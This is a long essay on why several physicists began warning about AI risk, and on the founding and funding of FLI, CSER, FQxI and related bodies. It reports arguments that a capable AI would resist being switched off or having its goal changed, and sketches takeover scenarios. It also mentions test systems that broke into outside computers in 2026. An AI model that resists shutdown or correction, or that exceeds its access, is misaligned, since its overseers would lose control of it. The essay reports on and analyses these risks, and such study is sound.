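Seth Lloyd, an engineer at MIT, looked for a limit that no design could avoid. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one state to a clearly different one, and the more energy the system has, the shorter the time. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

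2E / (πħ)

operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Lloyd imagined a laptop with a mass of one kilogram and put all of that mass into the formula as energy, using E = mc². The result is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, or 5 × 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's figure for a brain. Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach this limit. Nearly all the energy in a real laptop is locked up in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing.

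These numbers make it very unlikely that human brains are the best thinkers physics permits. Rees (2015) argued in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of "wet" brains but not of silicon computers. But knowing that greater intelligence is physically possible doesn't show how to build it. Einstein's formula implied in 1905 that a lump of metal contained enormous energy, but physicists didn't find a way to release much of it until the discovery of fission 33 years later. Computing power also isn't the same as intelligence, since a bad program gives bad answers however fast the computer runs it.

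### Why a clever machine might be dangerous

The physicists took the rest of the argument from other people. In a 1951 talk Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass humans and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Tegmark (2014) credits to him in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Tegmark credits the ideas about such a machine's goals to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who in 2001 proposed a "friendly" AI designed to protect human values.

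Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with almost any final goal would share certain incentives. More hardware, better software and a more accurate picture of the world help with nearly every task. Switching a machine off would end its work, so it has a reason to prevent that even without a built-in survival instinct. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would then no longer pursue the original one. Bostrom added that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so people can't count on a clever machine being wise or kind.

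In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) explained the danger with examples that a newspaper reader could follow. He wrote that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, and might give up control if they gave up their place as the smartest. He compared a clash of goals between AI and humans to building a dam where there is an anthill. The builders don't hate ants, but they still flood the anthill.

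The examples show that harm doesn't require malice and that intelligence can overcome physical strength. They are weaker evidence that people would lose control of something they designed. Engineers can test a machine and limit its access to the world, whereas tigers did not build humans or decide what humans could use. The worry must be that these precautions would fail against a machine smarter than its engineers, or that competition would lead companies to skip them.

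Aguirre (2015), in *The Odds On AI*, argued that the first AGI would probably be "insane". Evolution tested human minds in harsh environments for millions of generations, and what we call common sense is partly the stability this produced. He expected researchers to cobble the first AGI together from parts that barely worked with each other, many of them too opaque to inspect. His argument doesn't assume that the machine has a single fixed goal, so some objections that would defeat Omohundro's argument don't apply to it.

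He also applied a standard of proof from particle physics to AI. It frustrated him when people said they weren't worried about one outcome because they expected another. He wrote that even 99% confidence is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake, and that nobody would have built the Large Hadron Collider if it had had a 1% chance of creating a black hole that swallowed the world. Physicists had compelling arguments that this would not happen, and he wanted AI researchers to find or create equally compelling ones.

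### A goal for a world of particles

In his 2014 paper, Tegmark doubted that a machine which started out friendly would want to stay friendly, an idea that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's hope for a friendly AI relied on. A machine that understands the world better may find that its goal makes no sense. Suppose its designers tell it to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then it learns enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls, and nobody can say what it should do next. A goal like "make human life as meaningful as possible" might also turn out to make no sense.

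The machine might also come to see its goal as people see the spreading of their genes. Evolution shaped people to have as many surviving descendants as possible, but only indirectly, by giving them desires that usually had that result. People now understand this and use contraceptives, because they care about satisfying those desires and not about spreading their genes. A machine that understood how its designers had shaped it could likewise look for loopholes.

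His other objection is that a final goal would be hard to define. Winning at chess is a well-defined goal because the game has rules and an end, which a goal for the whole future of the universe lacks. Tegmark wrote that, to a physicist, a truly well-defined goal would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. But there may be no end of time, and an arrangement the machine achieved earlier would not last. The machine could instead score each possible arrangement for goodness, but there are more than a googolplex of them, a number with 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Most contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody has any experience by which to judge them.

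Tegmark listed several quantities that can be defined in terms of particles alone, including the universe's total computing capacity, the share of matter that makes up human bodies, and the amount of consciousness, if one accepts a theory that measures it. None looks like something we would want a machine to maximise. Maximising consciousness, for instance, would favour 10 billion people in unbearable pain over 9 billion happy ones. Humans are a historical accident rather than the best solution to any such problem, so a machine pursuing one of these goals could do better by getting rid of us. He concluded that people need to settle some of the hardest questions in philosophy before handing control to a superintelligence.

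Tegmark asks for more precision than people need to act well. A doctor can heal patients without defining health in terms of quarks, and a machine trained on human writing might also learn a workable idea of health. Tegmark could answer that rough ideas fail in unforeseen situations. A taste for sweet things, for example, kept our ancestors from starving but now makes people ill. His argument is therefore strongest against giving a machine one unlimited goal for all time, and much weaker against using it for tasks with a known context and a deadline, which he agreed can have clear goals.

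*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from physics. It proposes that AI safety is partly a question of stability, because a system that violates the physical conditions for lasting intelligence can't stay beneficial or predictable, whatever its goals. This could rule out some dangerous machines, but a machine might meet all of these conditions and still have no need for people.

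### The physicists who disagreed

*What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (Brockman, 2015) collects 186 short essays that Edge published in answer to its 2015 question, several of them by well-known physicists. The question mentioned Bostrom, Rees and Hawking, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a post by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Hardly any of the physicists denied that a thinking machine was possible.

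The best-known physicist who does deny it, at least for machines that only compute, is Roger Penrose of Oxford, who worked with Hawking on the theory of black holes. He starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so understanding must involve more than following rules. He inferred that the brain must use some undiscovered physics that no computer can imitate. In *Machines That Think?*, the biologist Kauffman (2015) sided with him.

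The AI theorist Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, called the argument clever but thought it had loopholes. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see that the statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent. If her own brain follows rules, she may not know what they are, let alone that they never lead to a contradiction. Tegmark challenged the physics, calculating in 2000 that the delicate quantum states Penrose needed would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds in the warm brain. That is far too short to affect neurons, which take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Penrose's supporters disputed Tegmark's assumptions.

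David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, thinks, contrary to Penrose, that physics proves AGI must be possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process. But in a 2012 essay he argued that the field had made almost no progress towards AGI because nobody understood creativity, the ability to come up with new explanations, and that more computing power would not help without that understanding. The cosmologist Smolin (2015) expressed similar doubts in *Our Concept Of Nature*. He believed that the mind must have a natural explanation, but did not believe that the brain merely runs algorithms specified in advance.

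In *What, Me Worry?*, Krauss (2015) estimated that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half the power humanity was using, while the brain needs about 10 watts. The brain was thus more efficient by a factor of 10¹². If computers doubled the work they did per watt every three years, they would need 40 doublings, or 120 years, to catch up.

Krauss's arithmetic is right, but his 10 terawatts depend on how much computing he thought a brain does. The supercomputer Frontier performs 1.685 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 21 megawatts, according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. At that efficiency, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second need about 12 kilowatts, or 800 million times less than Krauss supposed. Frontier is newer than his essay, but by his own rule seven years of progress improves efficiency only fivefold, so most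 of the gap comes from the different guesses about the brain. The paper questions whether operations per second are a good measure of what brains do, and argues that a superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need more energy than civilisation can supply. That may hold for a machine that simulates a brain cell by cell. A machine that only has to do the same tasks could need much less, as a pocket calculator does when it multiplies. And a dangerous machine doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain if its owners can pay for the electricity.

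Carlo Rovelli, who works on quantum gravity, agreed with Tegmark that thinking machines are possible but disagreed with him about what to do. In Edge's *Just Other Natural Creatures Of A Natural World*, he wrote that anyone who thinks such machines impossible must believe in something like black magic. But he compared the gap between the best computers and a child's brain to the gap between a drop of water and the Pacific, and called discussion of how to deal with thinking machines "totally premature". In the three-sentence *I Could Be Wrong*, Dyson (2015) wrote that he did not expect thinking machines in the foreseeable future, and that if he was wrong, his thoughts on the matter were irrelevant. Aguirre's complaint applies here, since the chance of being wrong is the reason to prepare.

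The Nobel Prize-winning cosmologist John Mather came closest to Tegmark's view. In *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride*, Mather (2015) noted that no known law of nature forbids AGI, expected it fairly soon because of the trillions of dollars going into electronics, and warned that we might not survive it. But he did not campaign on the issue. Physicists who believed that mind is matter could be alarmed, amused or indifferent about AI, so that belief alone can't explain why a few of them founded institutes.

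### From "possible" to "soon"

Physics gives the least support to the step from "possible" to "soon", and Tegmark at first made only modest claims about timing. Pogue, in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, quotes him as saying that the things people worried about might exist in 20, 50 or 100 years. Tegmark compared AI with nuclear weapons in 1925, when the danger would have been hard to explain. The comparison also helps his critics, because the neutron wasn't discovered until 1932 and a committee on atomic bombs in 1925 would have had very little to discuss.

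In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark relied on AI researchers, most of whom had put the odds of human-level machines within our lifetime above 50% at a recent conference. But his own institute had organised the conference, and researchers who took the question seriously were more likely to come. His fellow physicists were more cautious. Aguirre gave AGI about a 1% chance within ten years and 10% within thirty, because he suspected that matching evolution's work would take almost as much computation as evolution had used. Wilczek thought in 2019 that machines would need decades, if not centuries, to overtake humans. Transistors are far faster than neurons, but each has perhaps a hundred connections, compared with thousands for a neuron, and no factory can make sophisticated parts that multiply as cells do. In *Yes, But*, the physicist Gershenfeld (2015) warned that exponential growth usually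 runs into limits about when people start making extravagant claims for it.

Aguirre shows that someone could expect AGI to take a long time and still think the danger urgent. If his 10% chance of AGI within thirty years was right, and one AGI in ten would lead to extinction, which is a mild reading of his "deeply pessimistic" view, the risk over that period is 1%. That is more than 3,000 times the three in a million that Compton supposedly accepted for the atomic bomb. The 1% depends on both guesses, but they would have to be far too high for the risk to be negligible. Rees (2015) called scientists "rotten forecasters" in *How soon will robots take over the world?*, and if he is right, nobody should be confident that such machines are centuries away.

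Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known case for waiting. In 2023 he argued that it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe until somebody had a basic design for an AI as clever as a dog. In his view, safety engineers need a machine to work on, just as nobody could have made jet engines safe before they were invented.

AI systems became much more capable between 2023 and late 2026. METR, an American nonprofit that tests them, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, though METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks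 could not reliably measure anything longer. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The second score is on a corrected set of problems, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

These results come from tasks with answers that can be checked, which real research often lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who wrote the papers rejected both results. An intelligence explosion would need machines that are good at open-ended research. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that LeCun still did not consider language models,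 the kind of AI behind most of these systems, a viable path to human-level intelligence.

He may be right about that, but his argument for waiting is much weaker now. Engineers have capable systems to study, including some that broke into outside computers during tests in 2026. Rovelli's comparison to a drop of water also looks wrong, at least for mathematics and programming. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, because progress could stall at tasks where success is hard to check. But starting to prepare in 2015, about ten years before these systems existed, was not very early for a problem that might take decades to solve.

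### AI among the other dangers

The main reason to put AI ahead of other dangers, beyond its fast progress, is that the damage could be permanent. A nuclear war or an engineered plague would probably leave survivors. A hostile superintelligence, unlike a virus, could search for survivors and change its plans when they hid, so people might have no chance to recover. AI is also harder to stop because it offers more benefits than weapons do. A government loses little by giving up germ warfare, but few will want to give up a technology that might cure diseases and make its owners rich. And when Tegmark and his colleagues founded FLI in 2014, diplomats and scientists had worked on the danger of nuclear weapons for almost seventy years, while only a few people studied how to keep control of a superintelligence.

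Someone who wants stronger evidence before ranking dangers will rank them differently. Thousands of nuclear weapons exist, and pandemics have killed many millions of people, whereas the probability of losing control of a superintelligence is a matter of judgment. Rees had long ranked biological dangers high, and in his 2015 essay for Edge he wrote that AI, like synthetic biotechnology, already needed guidelines for responsible innovation. He was also less inclined than Tegmark to see the rise of machines as a disaster. He expected human thought to be a brief prelude to a machine culture that would spread far beyond the Earth, although he asked whether the machines would remain docile during that transition. CSER, which he helped to found, has studied engineered diseases and environmental collapse alongside AI.

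FLI, too, has always worked on other dangers besides AI. In 2017 it gave its first Future of Life Award to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet officer who refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. In 2022 it honoured the scientists who had warned of nuclear winter.

Wilczek (2015) was most afraid of military AI. In *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that incentives drive behaviour, and that an artificial soldier needs to be alert to threats and good at fighting them. If those values went even slightly wrong, he wrote, researchers could find they had created armies of "powerful, clever, vicious paranoiacs". He thought this was the most plausible way for powerful AI to go wrong, partly because armed forces have a lot of money and feel compelled to compete with each other.

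## How was the Future of Life Institute founded?

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre helped to found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. They had already spent more than eight years running another donor-funded organisation, which focused on the foundations of physics. There they learned how to raise private money, run grant competitions and organise conferences, and worked with Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded FLI.

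### Practice in physics

Tegmark and Aguirre set up the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) in 2005 to pay for research that ordinary funding agencies tend to avoid. Aguirre, Foster and Merali explain in *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?* that such agencies mostly support small advances by familiar methods, so even eminent scientists can struggle to get money for the questions that interest them most.

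The John Templeton Foundation, which aims to reconcile science and religion, gave FQxI $6.2 million in initial funding. Tegmark said the money had no conditions attached, and the physicist Sean Carroll, a critic of the foundation, was satisfied that FQxI was independent. Since 2006, FQxI has made 234 grants totaling $27 million. Frank Wilczek and Roger Penrose are members, and Martin Rees sits on its scientific advisory council.

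The argument for FQxI also applied to AI safety, because in 2014 few ordinary funders would have paid for research on how to control a machine that nobody had built.

FQxI also ran a yearly essay contest open to anyone. The 2014 question, one of the broadest FQxI had set, was "How Should Humanity Steer the Future?" *Foundational Questions Institute's Essay Contest* (2014), a blog's copy of the rules, lists Tallinn, the Gruber Foundation, Templeton and *Scientific American* as partners. Anders Sandberg, from Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, helped to publicise the contest. His message to a futurist mailing list, *Essay contest* (Sandberg, 2014), included the judging criteria, which gave twice as much weight to how interesting an essay was as to its relevance.

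The contest drew 155 entries. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder won with an essay that challenged the contest's question. She argued that humanity has plenty of ideas about what to do but fails to act on them, because people cannot intuitively grasp the consequences of collective behaviour and finding out takes too much time and effort. *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog about an entry to the contest, was also sceptical.

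Aguirre and colleagues published the top 14 essays as a book. Only one of the essay summaries mentions AI. It describes Daniel Dewey's essay, which proposed that governments fund research into threats from AI and biological engineering. Other winners proposed better science teaching, a secure physical store of human knowledge, and preparations for meeting aliens. So the contest was about humanity's future in general, and AI was a small part of it.

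### How the five founders met

The fullest account of how FLI's founders came together is from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that runs workshops on how to think and decide better. CFAR (2017) reports that Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre worked together on an FQxI conference in 2011. In March 2013 Tallinn, Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark attended a CFAR workshop. That autumn they got to know the rationality community in Boston, a group that had formed through the website Less Wrong and practised techniques for clearer reasoning.

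Several members of that community had just moved into a shared house they named Citadel. One of them was Viktoriya Krakovna, who had gone to a forerunner of the CFAR workshops in 2011, shortly before she came to Boston for her doctorate. She had not thought much about AI safety before then, but conversations in the community made her take the danger more seriously. She met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited the house.

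Tallinn linked the two groups, since he knew the physicists through FQxI and the rationalists through CFAR. He also brought money and experience, having helped to found CSER the year before. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Tegmark credited him with comparing technology to a rocket, where building a powerful one isn't enough because somebody also has to work out how to steer it and where to go.

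CFAR claims a large part in the institute's founding. Four of the five founders, all except Aguirre, had attended its workshops, and CFAR quotes Tegmark as saying that it was "instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute". But CFAR compiled these case studies to show its own influence, and the founders' attendance does not show that the workshops led them to start the institute. Tallinn had co-founded CSER before he attended the 2013 workshop. According to CFAR's own account, he, Aguirre and the Tegmarks already wanted to do more about existential risk when they met the Boston group.

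Krakovna guessed more cautiously that without the rationality community, FLI would probably have taken a different form and its first conference might not have happened. She thought some of the founders would most likely still have started another project to reduce existential risk. Her guess fits the order of events better than the idea that CFAR made the founders concerned about that risk. The community mainly supplied Krakovna herself and volunteers.

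FLI needed those people because volunteers did much of the work in its first year. Krakovna coordinated them, and Citadel served as their base. Some were Boston rationalists, and others came from universities or from groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. People elsewhere also helped, for example with the website. Tegmark said that seeing so many talented idealists had made him confident the founders could succeed.

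### March or May?

CFAR dates FLI's founding to March 2014, while the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* puts it in May, the month of the public launch. The simplest explanation is that the founders started the organisation in March and launched it publicly in May.

Aguirre and colleagues claim that the essay contest's success, together with the urgency of the issues it raised, inspired FLI. This is harder to fit into the timeline, because entries closed on 18 April. If the founders had already started FLI in March, the contest's success could not have given them the idea, though it may have encouraged them before the launch.

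Similar wording suggests a closer connection between the contest and the institute. In their call for essays, circulating by early February, the contest's organisers complained that optimistic visions of the future are rarer than dystopian ones and asked how humanity should "steer its own course" as new technologies arrive. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quotes FLI's first mission statement, in which the institute promised to support "optimistic visions of the future" and ways for humanity "to steer its own course". Aguirre and Tegmark were leading both organisations, and Tallinn was backing both. The contest and the institute therefore probably both came out of the same conversations, and neither had to inspire the other.

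That first mission statement, which FLI was still using in July 2015, included the phrase "safeguarding life" but did not mention AI or extinction. The present version, about steering technology away from large-scale risks, is more direct about the danger.

### The launch at MIT

FLI held its launch event, "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", in a lecture hall at MIT on the evening of 24 May 2014. Alan Alda, who had starred in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H* and presented science programmes, chaired the event.

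Tegmark showed a slide of the singer Justin Bieber beside Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet officer who may have prevented a nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Far more people know Bieber's name. Aguirre talked about society's "allocation of attention". Both were making a point about priorities that did not depend on any forecast about AI, since people can neglect even a decades-old danger from weapons that already exist.

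FLI later created the Future of Life Award, based on the same complaint, to honour people who did enormous good and got too little recognition for it. The first award went to Arkhipov's family. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, lists sixteen winners up to 2022, none of whom won for work on AI. They include Viktor Zhdanov and William Foege, who helped to eradicate smallpox, and three people who worked to protect the ozone layer.

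The launch panel was just as varied. According to *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014), George Church of Harvard covered synthetic biology, and his colleague Ting Wu covered personal genetics. Andrew McAfee, who studies digital business at MIT, discussed how new machines create wealth and inequality. Only two of the five panellists had AI as their main subject. Wilczek covered its near future and autonomous weapons, which were also his greatest worry in his essay for Edge the following year, and Tallinn covered its long-term prospects.

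The founders were already planning a large conference solely on AI, though a stranger in the audience could reasonably have taken FLI for a general institute on technology and risk.

### The New Year's resolution

Tegmark's best-known account of how FLI began gives a wrong date. He told Wiblin and Harris in 2022 that on 1 January 2015 he had promised his wife to stop complaining about anything unless he put some time into fixing it, a resolution he called "put up or shut up". He had often complained that people didn't take AI safety seriously, and he said the resolution led him to work on starting FLI and then to hold its first conference, in Puerto Rico.

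By 1 January 2015, however, FLI had been public for seven months. The conference began the next day, according to FLI's review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015). About 80 people travelled to an island to attend, so they must have been invited before 1 January.

Tegmark most likely made the resolution on 1 January 2014 and misremembered the year. That date is a few weeks before the essay contest and about two or three months before FLI's founding, which fits the order he described. He may instead have made it in 2015 and been wrong about its effects, but he remembered the effects in more detail than the date, and people often get the year wrong when recalling something from eight years earlier. In 2017 he still dated FLI's creation correctly, to 2014, in the epilogue of his book *Life 3.0*, according to SuperSummary's study guide.

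Even with the date corrected, the resolution explains only the last step. Tegmark had already given his talk on the future of life for Bostrom's institute in 2013, and had met Krakovna that autumn. By his account, he came to feel obliged to act at New Year. He told his interviewer that he was "a doer" who grows impatient when people keep talking. He also said he chooses projects by asking how important an issue is, how likely an effort is to succeed, and whether he is unusually well placed to help.

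Tegmark has told another story about what moved him. The Observer journalist Andrew Anthony describes him weeping outside the Science Museum in London after an exhibition that ran from Charles Babbage's calculating machine to a replica of Apollo 11. It had struck Tegmark that whenever people came to understand some aspect of themselves, they made it obsolete. If that is what he felt, he was responding to the idea that machines can take over whatever people come to understand, including thought. That is much closer to his argument that intelligence doesn't need flesh and blood than to guilt about the bomb or practice with accelerator risks. But he told the story in an interview about a book on AI, which gave him good reason to remember feelings that suited the subject.

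### Musk's gift

At the end of the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. The gift was large for the field, equal to about five years of the combined budgets of two of the older organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put each budget at about $1 million a year. Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million to Musk's gift.

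FLI used the money to fund outside researchers. It invited applications from around the world and received nearly 300. On 1 July 2015 it announced that 37 teams, roughly one applicant in eight, would share about $7 million, an average of about $190,000 each. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the grants would last up to three years, and FLI would keep the remaining $4 million for the areas that proved most promising.

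FLI calls this the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety. Tegmark and Aguirre had been running grant rounds for physicists since 2006, so they knew how to find applicants and organise experts to judge them. That experience made them useful to a donor who wanted to support a field with very few established researchers.

The founders chose to work on AI before Musk's gift tied much of FLI's early work to it. They had spent 2014 preparing a conference on the subject. They also kept some wider interests. In April 2015 FLI held a meeting on the risks of biotechnology, with Church among the participants. Later that year it joined a campaign to discourage investment in companies that make nuclear weapons. Aguirre launched the forecasting site Metaculus, which Conn described as "something of an offshoot" of FLI. Aguirre hoped that better forecasts of technological progress would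 help organisations like his own decide what to do.

### A fortune in cryptocurrency

For several years after that, FLI remained a fairly small charity. According to the EA Forum, it received 1,500 donations between its founding and December 2022, along with a total of $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term prospects.

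In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency reportedly worth $665.8 million. This was far more than all of these donations combined and about 67 times Musk's gift.

That figure is a valuation, and a charity may end up with much less in cash, because cryptocurrency prices can collapse within weeks and selling a very large holding tends to drive the price down further. Even so, the gift was large enough to change what FLI could be. If FLI had turned only a tenth of it into cash, it would still have had more than six times what Musk gave.

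In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant programme on a range of global catastrophic risks, funded by Buterin's gift. The $25 million was less than 4% of the gift's reported value. FLI also created doctoral fellowships in Buterin's name for students working on the existential dangers of AI.

Having more money to give away also made FLI's mistakes more visible. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that FLI learned of the newspaper's views only during its checks, some months after the offer, and then withdrew it immediately. By his account the checks worked, but they came late for an organisation that handles so much money.

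Volunteers ran FLI from a shared house in Boston in 2014. By 2026 it had more than 35 full-time staff, its headquarters in Campbell, California, and a presence in Washington, London and Brussels. It now describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. It can be the oldest only if "think tank" is defined narrowly enough to exclude MIRI, which was already working on the dangers of AI when FLI began.

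### The founders change careers

Founding FLI also changed the founders' work. Tegmark moved his MIT research group from cosmology to machine learning in about 2016, two years after FLI began. He then helped launch MIT's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, which works on both AI and physics.

Tegmark's main subject was what he called "intelligible intelligence". Engineers train most modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until each system performs well, so nobody can say how it works. Tegmark wanted to treat such a system as only the first stage. In the second, researchers would extract what it had learned and put that knowledge into a system that people could understand and trust.

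Wiblin and Harris describe a project in which the group took 100 well-known or complicated equations from physics, made a table of values for each one, and tested whether a program could work out the equation from the numbers alone. Wiblin and Harris also report that the program took an hour to find that planets move in ellipses, which took Johannes Kepler four years. The comparison is too generous to the program, because Kepler also had to work out what kind of curve to look for when nearly everyone expected circles. Still, Tegmark was approaching AI safety as a physicist, looking for a short formula behind a mass of data, much as he had done with maps of galaxies.

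Krakovna became a professional AI researcher partly because she had helped to found FLI. She met the leaders of DeepMind at the Puerto Rico conference, which eventually led to a job on the company's AI safety team. She also told CFAR that she would have been less likely to work on AI safety without the Boston community.

Aguirre moved from physics into management. Tegmark was still FLI's president when his interview came out in July 2022, but by October 2025 Aguirre held that title. Aguirre is now also chief executive, and Tegmark chairs the institute. The interviewer suggested that Tegmark was a "founder character", who starts things and finds partners to keep them going. Tegmark answered "maybe", but the description fits how he and Aguirre came to divide the work at FLI.

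The physicist Max Tegmark helped to found the Future of Life Institute, and to give away millions of dollars for AI research, before AI became his own field. His expertise in AI therefore can't explain why he began campaigning, though it later made him better informed.

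## Was it physics, or a small network of people and donors?

Two years before Jaan Tallinn helped bring physicists and rationalists together at FLI, he played a similar role in founding the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER is a useful test of the network explanation because only one of its three founders, Martin Rees, was a working physicist, and one of them soon wrote an account of how they had met.

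### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011, the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen on the way to a conference dinner. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, reports that when Price asked what he did these days, Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay attention to the risk from AI. He added that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

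Price had heard of the intelligence explosion, but he recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) that he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone somebody from the software business. He was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, a chair named after the man who drafted the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. He already knew Rees, then master of Trinity College, and thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn. Tallinn came to Cambridge to give a public lecture, the three met, and they agreed to set up a centre. Its website went online in June 2012. A case study in REF 2021, Britain's assessment of university research, dates the founding to that November.

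CSER's *Huw Price* lists a book on time's arrow, the puzzle of why time seems to run only one way, and ten years as director of a Centre for Time in Sydney. Neither Price nor Hebden names the Copenhagen conference, but it may have been the FQxI conference that Tallinn worked on with its organizers, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, in the same year as the taxi ride. If so, Price, a philosopher, and Tallinn, a programmer, met through a physics conference, though neither did physics for a living.

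Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford helped set up CSER. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by CSER's acting manager, reported that FHI gave the new centre the highest priority. FHI had been working on it behind the scenes for nine months because none of the founders could do so full-time. It prioritised the centre partly because academics as prominent as Rees and Price could influence policy and public opinion.

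In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price argued that a real danger is more dangerous if it sounds like science fiction, because serious people may fail to study it. CSER's advisers soon included Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the biologist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Price told Hebden that he and his colleagues had chosen eminent people deliberately, "to counter any perception of flakiness".

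Tallinn funded CSER's start, and CSER then found two more sponsors: Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism group that gives career advice, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York. The Templeton World Charity Foundation later supported a large project there, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price*. Even so, CSER had no research team until 2015, when its first three postdoctoral researchers were due to start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its executive director, said people wrongly imagine that a university simply gives money to a centre with famous founders.

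Price had got into the subject through Tallinn's worry about AI, but Rees's influence quickly broadened CSER's work to synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering. Its monthly seminars began with a debate on experiments that made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch multiplied the small chance of an escape by the number of people a pandemic might kill, and concluded that each laboratory doing this work caused the equivalent of at least 2,000 deaths a year. Derek Smith, one of the H5N1 researchers, answered that the world needs the research to know which mutations to fear and whether to stockpile treatments. Lipsitch's calculation resembles Adrian Kent's figure of 120 expected deaths from the Brookhaven collider, though Lipsitch had much more evidence that the danger was real.

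### Nine organisations

At least nine bodies that deal with threats to humanity, or with forecasting them, appeared between 2000 and 2022.

| Body | Year | Founders | Their training | First money | Part played by physicists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, later MIRI | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins | Self-taught; internet business | The Atkinses | None |
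| B612 Foundation | 2002 | Piet Hut, Ed Lu, Clark Chapman, Rusty Schweickart | Astrophysics, applied physics, planetary science, aeronautics | Private donations | Co-founders |
| FHI | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | Mainly philosophy | James Martin's gift to Oxford | None in founding it |
| CSER | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Philosophy, astrophysics, a physics degree followed by programming | Tallinn | Rees co-founded it; Hawking advised |
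| FLI | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark | Cosmology, programming, statistics, psychology | Volunteers' time, then Elon Musk's gift | Two cosmologists led it |
| Metaculus | 2015 | Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin, Max Wainwright | Physics and astrophysics | Unclear | Founders |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Huw Price and colleagues | Mainly philosophy | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust | Hawking spoke at the opening |
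| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks | Computer science | Donors in effective altruism | None |
| Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), Chicago | By 2022 | Daniel Holz | Astrophysics | Unclear; FLI is a later or early funder | Founder |

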